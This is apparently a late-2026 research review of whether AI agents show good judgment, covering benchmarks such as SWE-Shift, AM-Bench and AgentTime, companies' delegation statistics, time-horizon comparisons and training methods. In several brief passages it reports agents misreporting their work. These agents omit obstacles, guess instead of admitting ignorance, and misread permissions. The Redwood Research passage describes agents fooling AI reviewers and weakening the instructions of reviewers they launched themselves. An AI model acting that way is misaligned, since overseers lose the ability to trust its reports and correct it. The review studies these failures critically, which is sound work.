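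Part of the difficulty is that these tests can't be reused once models have trained on the answers. After the SDPO paper entered the training data, Epoch AI could no longer use it to test whether a new model could invent such a method. Every new shadow evaluation needs an unpublished paper, authors willing to share it, and days of their time for the review. To measure a trend, researchers must repeat this for each generation of models with questions of similar difficulty, and finding those questions also takes expert judgment.

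## Do agents notice when the situation changes, and act on it?

Agents often miss a change that nobody points out, and they cope better when a user announces it. In the best-controlled test so far, most coding agents succeeded only 20–35% as often when something relevant changed partway through a job as when nothing did. By this measure, the strongest agents did no better than much weaker ones, which suggests that this part of judgment hasn't improved as fast as the ability to carry out tasks.

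### Changing the conditions during a run

The situation could change in several ways after Dana's agent starts moving the budget meeting. Omar's email could arrive and change the facts. Dana could change the requirements by adding that the meeting has to end before a client call. Or someone else could be about to book the last free room, leaving the agent little time to act.

*EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that use a web browser, describes such changes using x, the current state of the website (or calendar), and G, the set of states that would satisfy the user. News of Omar's illness changes G but not x, so a Friday booking that was right becomes wrong even though the calendar is the same. An agent that judges its progress only by the steps it has completed won't notice the change.

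The timing of the change matters too. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sends a web agent each new requirement when the agent reaches a set stage of the task, such as having seen the search results for a flight. Agents reached the first of these stages 57% of the way through the original task on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. A test that always sent the change at the 57% mark would therefore interrupt some agents before they had searched and others when they had nearly finished.

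*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) extends the idea to a series of tasks in one environment. Agents save notes on how the environment works. Some of the rules then change without announcement, and the agents have to use their tools to find out which notes are out of date.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) scores several of these skills separately. Agents work in a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps, where events happen whether or not the agent acts.

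| Skill | Example | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under | 69% | 62% |
| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is unclear or impossible, and ask | 52% | 27% |
| Adaptability | Update the calendar if a friend suggests another time | 40% | 42% |
| Time | Order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0% | 8.5% |

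An average human annotator can solve every task in Gaia2, though more slowly than any of the models. The clock keeps running while a model thinks. GPT-5 got 5% of the timed tasks right at its lowest reasoning effort, but at its highest it was too slow and scored zero. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during thinking, its score rose to 34%, so slowness was only part of the problem.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the performance levels are out of date. The four skills were also tested on different tasks, and the adaptability tasks may simply be harder than the execution tasks.

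### The same run with and without a change

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by changing one thing partway through an otherwise identical run. A coding agent starts work on a real software problem, then the researchers save everything about the run and restart it twice from that point. One copy continues undisturbed. In the other, something relevant changes: a colleague edits the code, a tool starts requiring different commands, or the user revises the goal. A correct solution always remains possible. The test has 120 such scenarios and introduces each change at nine different points.

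| System | Success without the change | Success with the change | Share of undisturbed successes that survived the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21% | 8% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13% | 5% | 30% |

All 17 systems did worse after a change. Without a change, Astra succeeded five times as often as Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, yet both kept about 30% of their successes after one. The last column doesn't rise with the first, as it should if systems that execute better also handled change better. But the comparison may make the weaker systems look better than they are, because the few problems they solve are probably easy ones that a change disrupts less.

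Some of the drop also comes from stricter marking. After a change, an agent must preserve other people's valid work and check the current state of things before it finishes. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol regained access to current information about the task, then edited the code without checking that information again. The code passed the original tests, but the run failed, partly because the agent had skipped that final check. All 17 systems scored zero both when tools began to work differently and when evidence had gone out of date. These zeros may mean that the test demands a procedure competent programmers would sometimes skip, but there are no human results to compare them with.

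Other failures are harder to excuse. While GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a problem in Django, a widely used web framework, a collaborator added a new programming interface to the code. The agent used the interface at first, then deleted it while finishing its own work. All 39 of the original tests still passed despite the deletion.

Telling an agent that something has changed helps only a little. For five systems weaker than Astra, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then an up-to-date view of the workspace, and finally deleted the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the rate of success in both copies by 6–9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Deleting the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems, so agents seem to fail partly because they keep relying on outdated information in their prompts. Letting them process more text made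 almost no difference beyond a certain point.

### When the user announces the change

Agents' performance drops much less when a user states the change outright. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two versions of 24 everyday, office and technical tasks. One version contained the final information from the start. The other began with an outdated detail, which the user corrected as soon as the agent used it. Of the 360 pairings of a model with a task, 52 succeeded in the first version but failed in the second, and 20 did the reverse. A late correction shouldn't help, so those 20 improvements are presumably mostly chance, and chance should produce about as many losses. That leaves roughly 32 real losses, or 9% of the pairings.

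Zhang and colleagues found no clear loss in performance when agents received requirements gradually instead of all at once. In their 181 web tasks, users keep revising their requests. Someone who wanted a daytime flight might later accept an overnight one, but only if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, met every requirement on just 28–43% of the tasks. These low scores seem to come mostly from the difficulty of the tasks. The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks with all the requirements given at once, and found that receiving them gradually improved the result in 32% of the comparisons and worsened it in 28%.

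Those 30 tasks only added requirements, so they don't test how agents handle a new requirement that replaces an old one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the highest success rate of the five models, also graded all the answers, including its own.

A better harness can partly make up for a model's difficulty adapting to changes. When a revision arrived, rewriting all the instructions so far into one current request helped DeepSeek's model meet an average of 72% of requirements, up from 65%, in fewer steps. Restarting the browser lowered the average to 59%, because the agent lost useful progress.

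Telling agents about a change doesn't always prevent failure. On SWE-Shift, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero when a hidden requirement was revealed midway, and even Fable 5.1 scored only 16%.

### Asking for what is missing

Sometimes the agent can't look up the information it needs because only the user knows it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a user study in which people changed their minds partway through a run and had preferences they might not think to mention. The agent filled such gaps with whatever assumptions were convenient. When it looked up ticket prices in Seattle, it assumed that the user lived in Washington State for one attraction but not for another, where claiming residency required ticking a box.

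Trinh and colleagues measured how much this habit hurts performance. When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of their database tasks within three attempts. When it had to find the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39%. On software tasks, its score fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%. The GPT models rarely asked anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

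*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, 25% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal.

When instructions were unclear, agents asked for clarification in only about 10% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so the low rates aren't purely a weakness of the model.

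Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the success rates understate what asking could achieve. If every run that asked had gone as well as the same agent's runs with full instructions, the success rate with a missing goal would have been 37%. Most of the remaining gap comes from runs in which the agent never asked. When the limits were missing, the success rate was zero. The agents completed 77.5% of those tasks but broke an unstated rule in nearly every run. This is weak evidence about their judgment, because they had to obey rules that nobody had told them.

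### Can agents keep to a requested time?

Models have no internal clock, so an agent has to work out the time from clues such as timestamps in its tools' output. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on 222 tasks by adding one instruction to work for a full period of between about a minute and 60 hours.

| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | How much longer it ran when asked for 16 times as long |
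|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2 | 12 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8 | 5 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |

Swapping the harnesses of Astra and Fable made much less difference than swapping the models. Fable, running in Codex, was asked to spend 75 seconds on a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and took 15 minutes to answer.

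It's debatable whether stopping early is bad judgment. Fable mostly takes as long as a task needs, and extra time rarely helped any of the agents. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same whether the user requested the longest period or the shortest. But the user had asked for the full period, and stopping early sometimes lowered the score. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped too soon and scored 36% when the user requested 15 minutes of work, but it scored 100% when the user requested an hour.

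An agent that ends on time may still not have used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs. In 14, Astra seemed to finish and then slept. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

The agents were also poor at predicting how long they would take to finish a task. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. All three usually overestimated the time, whereas people tend to underestimate it. Afterwards, they could say fairly accurately how long a run had taken, but only when the transcript contained clues about time. Without those clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4.

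### Evidence that agents don't use

An agent can miss a change if it doesn't check for one. In another part of their test, Zhu and colleagues had an operation, such as a booking, return an unclear reply. The operation had worked in half of these runs and failed in the other half. Agents completed 37% of the tasks when it had worked, about the same as in ordinary runs, but only 8% when it had failed. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached the unclear reply, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully tried again. Most agents evidently carried on as if the operation had worked. If Dana's calendar replied only that it had received a request, such an agent would tell her that the invitations had gone out.

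*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) investigates where errors enter long runs. In its opening example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

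Only two of the agent's 98 actions in the 22-minute run changed anything outside the agent. One was the new account name, and the other was the message to the wrong person. Those two actions ruined the run because the agent never reconsidered whether it had reached Alex, though a count of harmful actions would make the run look almost flawless.

For their main study, Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 other failed runs by teams of agents and find the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence of the mistake appeared in the transcript before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on regardless. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents made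 a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief.

These figures probably exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that noticed a contradiction and recovered would probably have succeeded, so its run wouldn't be in the sample. The labels are also uncertain because no human repeated Claude's annotation, although Claude placed the error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

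Some failures had nothing to do with judgment. In one set of 58 runs, 26 ended when a content filter cut off the model coordinating the others. In 25 of these, the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had given.

### Why reliability needs its own measure

An agent that usually handles changes well may still be unsafe to leave alone. If it handles each case correctly with probability p, and the cases are independent, it handles k cases in a row with probability pᵏ. At 90% per case, the chance of getting eight in a row right is

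0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

So if Dana's agent correctly handles nine out of ten disrupted meetings, it will more likely than not get at least one of the next eight wrong. To have a 90% chance of getting all eight right, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose one always handles nine kinds of disruption and never handles a tenth, while another has a 90% chance of handling any kind. Both average 90% if the ten kinds are equally common. But Dana can learn which kind the first agent gets wrong and deal with it herself, whereas the second could fail on any of them.

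AM-Bench ran each version of each task three times. With unclear instructions, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once on 36% of the versions, compared with 28% for agents in the NullClaw harness. But NullClaw's agents succeeded all three times on 12%, compared with 10% for Codex's. Codex would be the better choice if someone can check the results and discard the failures, and NullClaw would be better if nobody can.

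The same arithmetic accounts for much of the collapse that Trinh and colleagues found. Their tasks contain about four gaps each, and an agent fails unless it resolves all of them. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If gaps and attempts were independent, it would resolve all four on 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be

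1 − (1 − 0.14)³ ≈ 36%

which is close to the 39% it actually scored. An agent can therefore find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

### Do agents admit what they don't know or couldn't do?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, among factual questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

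The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, and a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. It also comes from factual questions rather than decisions during a task, so it's only indirect evidence about agents. Still, the large spread among leading models suggests that frequent guessing isn't inherent to how they work.

Agents can also misjudge the limits of their authority. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had taken routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended.

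An agent that notices a problem also has to tell someone about it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much less common. Without such instructions, Dana might read that the meeting is arranged and never learn that the agent couldn't open the budget file it was supposed to attach.

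## How well do agents do the work organisations give them?

By late 2026, several AI companies and research groups had published figures on how well agents handle their everyday work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was twice the rate in March, but people at OpenAI and elsewhere still had to steer, correct or reject much of the agents' work. Real work includes the unclear requests and half-documented systems that most tests leave out, but its results are harder to interpret than test results because people choose which jobs to hand over and often can't be sure whether the agent succeeded.

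### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how the company makes these estimates. An AI agent reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents and classifies tasks as successes or failures. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes. A November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, updated the method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new success rates for work that agents finished without human intervention.

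| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed more often when people help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting those tasks as successes would therefore more than double the unaided success rate for that period.

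Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes a lot of work that depends on judgment. Anyone can see whether a repaired script runs, but researchers may not know for months whether an experiment was worth doing. Agents also did little high-level planning, which in August still made up a minimal share of the text they produced for OpenAI's researchers. So these success rates mostly describe how well agents carry out tasks.

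Counting only unaided successes can penalise good judgment. Suppose Dana's agent discovers that Omar is ill, asks her what to do and moves the meeting to a day when he is back. If a classifier treats her answer as an intervention, it won't count that run as an unaided success, but it might count a run in which the agent books Friday without asking, if it detects only that the invitations went out.

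Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without intervention 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Agents therefore did better at the work that takes more judgment, since someone monitoring a training run has to decide whether an odd reading matters, while programs can check much of the code for running models. Agents could have scored lower on the code because those tasks were longer or the software was more complicated.

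The spread in success rates also makes the trend hard to interpret, as OpenAI acknowledges, because researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Shifting a tenth of all delegated work from the kind with a 25% success rate to the kind with a 79% rate would raise the overall rate by 5.4 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. Some such shift did happen, since monitoring was among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August. But about 43% of the work would have to shift this way to explain the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, so the agents have probably improved too.

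People may also be checking less. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest moment of an average day. Someone supervising four agents has less time to notice each one's mistakes, and the classifier may count an unnoticed mistake as a success.

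In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. These are impressions from inside one company, but they suggest that agents are contributing more to research ideas, from a low base.

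### How often do people step in?

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The 88% could include both changes where a person gave one hint and changes where a person wrote half the code. The other 12% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which covers only tasks of a certain length.

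Anthropic found that its own staff intervened less often in Claude Code sessions between August and December 2025. The average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled. Staff may have been watching less closely, but the rising success rate makes that explanation less likely. They may also have learned to write better instructions.

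Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The results from its own staff are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because people were available to correct the agent about three times a session. The same agents might do much worse with nobody there to correct them.

Claude Code also paused on its own to ask for clarification, about twice as often as people interrupted it, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an AI Agent Economy blog post about the study. This is more encouraging than the results from AM-Bench, where most agents rarely asked even when the goal was missing. But the number of questions doesn't show how many addressed a real gap, or how many gaps the agent missed.

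The length of unattended runs can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Claude Code's longest runs, which had been growing since the autumn, became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests two causes. The number of users doubled by mid-February, and people returning from holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

### Would an employer accept the work?

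Epoch AI tests agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The agents have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI grades the results by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

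The six models that Hong tested in November also fell short, even the two with the highest scores of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general ability.

Agents that score 65% may be less than two thirds of the way to doing the work. Hong and colleagues point out that agents may be meeting the easier requirements first. Small failure rates also compound when a task has many requirements.

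The failures described in the October round involve both execution and judgment.

| What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the amount of text too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer | Mostly execution: a setting was wrong |
| Astra presented those missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing | Judgment: it misread what the evidence meant |
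| Agents suggested promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that people could act on | Both: choosing a useful test and working out the details |
| Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but crammed too much information into its own | Mostly judgment: it didn't choose what to leave out |

The first two failures come from the same experiment. The second is more serious because someone who believed Astra's explanation could publish a false finding about other models, whereas a researcher who noticed the wrong setting could fix it and rerun the experiment.

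The agents generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. This supports the idea that agents' judgment lags behind their ability to carry out tasks, though the tasks differ in other ways too. For instance, an agent may produce a crowded chart partly because it has poor visual skills.

The average score also leaves out some of the progress. In February, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to get agents to do Ho's job, and they failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and partly automated the work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that agents have learned to do, the average will understate their improvement.

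These results come from one small employer, Epoch AI, using its own tasks and standards. Human first drafts might not meet every requirement either. When METR asked software maintainers to review changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. Scoring Epoch AI's staff on the same tasks would show how much of the missing 35% is specific to agents.

### Freelance projects

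The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects that professionals have already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates for agents tested up to mid-2026:

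| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best result rose from six projects to 38 in less than a year. Even Fable 5 fell short of the professional on more than four fifths of the projects. Newer models have come out since, so the best available agent may well do better.

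Some of the increase comes from a better harness. The three newest models in the table could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the project reached its spending limit. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

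One architecture project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it came from an image generator and didn't show the agent's 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A client would have to open the 3D file to discover this.

An AI judge did much worse than people at catching such problems. After the researchers adjusted how strict it was, it matched human evaluators on earlier models. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

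OpenAI's records also rely on an AI classifier. Judging code is probably easier for an AI than judging a 3D model, so the error may be much smaller. But if newer agents fool the classifier more easily, as they did the freelance judge, part of the rise from 23% to 46% could be measurement error. People could check this by grading a random sample of the same tasks from both months.

Agents score low on freelance work partly for reasons other than poor judgment. They have trouble operating professional software, and they still can't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Yet current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Across the whole index, agents' success didn't fall on tasks that took professionals longer, and if anything it rose slightly. A time horizon therefore can't summarise how well agents do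 this kind of work.

### Do agents make experienced programmers faster?

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still save its user time. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 jobs, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

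In a follow-up that Becker and colleagues published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect. The true benefit is probably larger, because many of the people AI helped most were unwilling to work without it. AI seems to have become more useful to these programmers since early 2025, but the trial can't show by how much.

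The first trial is also a reason to be careful with surveys, because METR's programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI surveyed 101 people there, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. They clearly value the agents, but they may also misjudge how much the agents help.

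### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

METR's tests gave the best agents a time horizon of about 40 hours in November, yet OpenAI's agents, working without help, failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. Naam argues that such gaps show benchmarks badly mislead people about what agents can do in real jobs. He calculates that, for the same models at 80% success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal records and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

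These ratios compare the companies' records with METR horizons estimated from models' ECI scores, not with horizons METR measured directly. For the best models on 1 September, the estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two task lengths, and fit the same kind of curve that METR uses. The October success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so the log odds fall by 0.46 for each doubling of task length. The two horizons are then

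h₅₀ = 2.8 × 2^(−0.16/0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours

h₈₀ = 2.2 × 2^(−1.386/0.46) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

This is close to Naam's figure, though it comes from only two success rates and extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks.

The 26.7-hour figure is more doubtful. It is an 80% horizon, whereas METR's direct measurement in November was about 40 hours at 50%. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of the newest models, their 80% horizon should be about seven hours. This is close to the 6.6 hours implied by the ratio of 33 (33 × 12 minutes). The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore plausible, but 133 and 177 are probably too high.

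The conversion from ECI is a likely source of the problem. Each additional point on the index multiplies the estimated horizon, so an error of a few points can become a large error in hours. The larger ratios are also based on the best models available, which the companies' staff may not have been using.

Even the smaller ratios depend on the chosen success rate. METR's 40-hour time horizon is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours at 50% success, but the ratio rises to 33 at 80%. OpenAI's agents do many kinds of work with very different success rates. Combining them flattens the curve of success rate against task length, which makes the 80% horizon particularly short.

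Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. METR repairs or removes faulty tasks, but an OpenAI researcher can ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to make a hopeless idea work. If a fifth of the tasks at each length were impossible, agents would be succeeding at 57.5% and 44% of the possible ones, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. If slightly more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80% on the full set. The true share of impossible tasks at OpenAI could be much smaller, and recognising an impossible request early is part of good judgment.

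METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from skilled newcomers, and on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI estimates at 12 minutes would take at least an hour by METR's measure.

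Together, these two adjustments could account for most of the gap. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the ratio of 33 would fall by a factor of about 2.7. The difference in human time would reduce it by another factor of five to 18, which would leave a ratio of about 2.5 at the low end of that range and no gap at the high end. Nobody has measured the figures behind either adjustment for OpenAI's tasks, so Naam could still be right, but a ratio of 33 can't be taken as the size of a gap in judgment.

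METR's results support part of Naam's argument. Kinniment and colleagues found that results on METR's more expensive tasks were closer to OpenAI's internal results. Part of the gap therefore appears within METR's tests, and OpenAI's classifier and researchers' choices about what to delegate can't explain that part. Horizons measured on cheap, easily checked tasks probably overstate how well agents handle other work.

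Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has risen much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predict. The published success rates only partly support this. Repeating the calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the slow end of METR's range of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The 80% horizon had grown by less than a third, because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would show whether agents really improved so little on them.

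Naam also addresses the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task under human supervision. Comparing Anthropic's agents with OpenAI's would require their unaided success rates for tasks of each length.

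## Would training that improves execution also improve judgment?

Training a model on work that a program can check also makes it better at some work that can't be checked this way, but these gains are smaller and seem to level off early. Companies could also improve judgment by training models against graders that assess quality, letting them learn from real use, or giving agents the background knowledge a colleague has. All of these methods depend on good feedback or information, which is scarcest for decisions whose results take months to appear.

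### Carry-over from tasks a program can check

When a program does the grading, the only signal in reinforcement learning is whether the final result passes. That can still teach some judgment. An agent that drops a hopeless approach early will solve more problems than one that persists, so training rewards the habit even though nobody scores the decision itself. This signal doesn't help when two results both pass but one is much better, or when nobody can quickly tell whether a result is right. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

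Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the carry-over directly. They trained copies of a small open model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. For some copies the reward came from checking the final answer, and for others it came from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences to score whole replies. The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred each copy's replies to those of a reference model.

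| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 59% | 4% | 27% |
| Maths problems, answers checked | 80% | 83% | 30% | 64% |
| Questions from many fields, answers checked | 78% | 84% | 35% | 66% |
| Half maths, half conversation, reward model | 79% | 81% | 54% | 77% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79% | 82% | 61% | 79% |

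Training the model on maths made it much better at programming and also improved its conversation. On AlpacaEval, the improvement was 45% as large as the one from training on conversation, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large. But more training of the same kind probably wouldn't close the rest of the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30% on AlpacaEval and 65% on Arena-Hard.

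Changing the grader alone didn't help much either. A grader that measures quality is most useful on tasks where answers can vary in quality. Replacing the answer checker with a reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by four points with maths problems and by 13 with the broader questions.

These were small models giving single replies, and good conversation isn't the same as good judgment. The AI judge may also share some of the reward model's preferences, which would raise the scores of the copies trained with it. Still, training on both maths and conversation kept nearly all the maths gains and most of the conversation gains, so a company wouldn't have to give up one for the other.

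### Graders that score quality

A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by experts, that a grader model applies to each attempt. A rubric for Dana's request could give points for checking whether anyone essential is away and for asking before giving up Thursday's room. The agent would then get feedback on its decision within seconds, rather than on Friday at ten, when the consequences would appear.

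A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and an agent can also learn to get high scores for bad work. In the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. Even if it accepted every project that people accepted, people rejected about two thirds of the projects it accepted. If a company had used that judge to train the model, most of the rewards would have gone to projects that people rejected.

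Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar problems with AI reviewers. Agents sometimes wrote reports that convinced a reviewer they had achieved something they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical.

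Anthropic also had trouble with a grader when choosing examples of good behaviour in ethical dilemmas to train Claude on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried selecting the examples with the preference model that normally scores Claude's answers, but this worked even worse than asking a language model to remove runs containing misbehaviour. They think the preference model was poor at assessing behaviour in these situations.

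Progress can be fast when the grader is good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured each kind, and testing an idea took about 30 minutes of training. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

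The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So if someone built a benchmark for judgment as good as these, agents might well find ways to train for it. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world behaviour, and that it didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Someone would also have to design the judgment benchmark, and agents can't yet do this well.

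### Learning from real use

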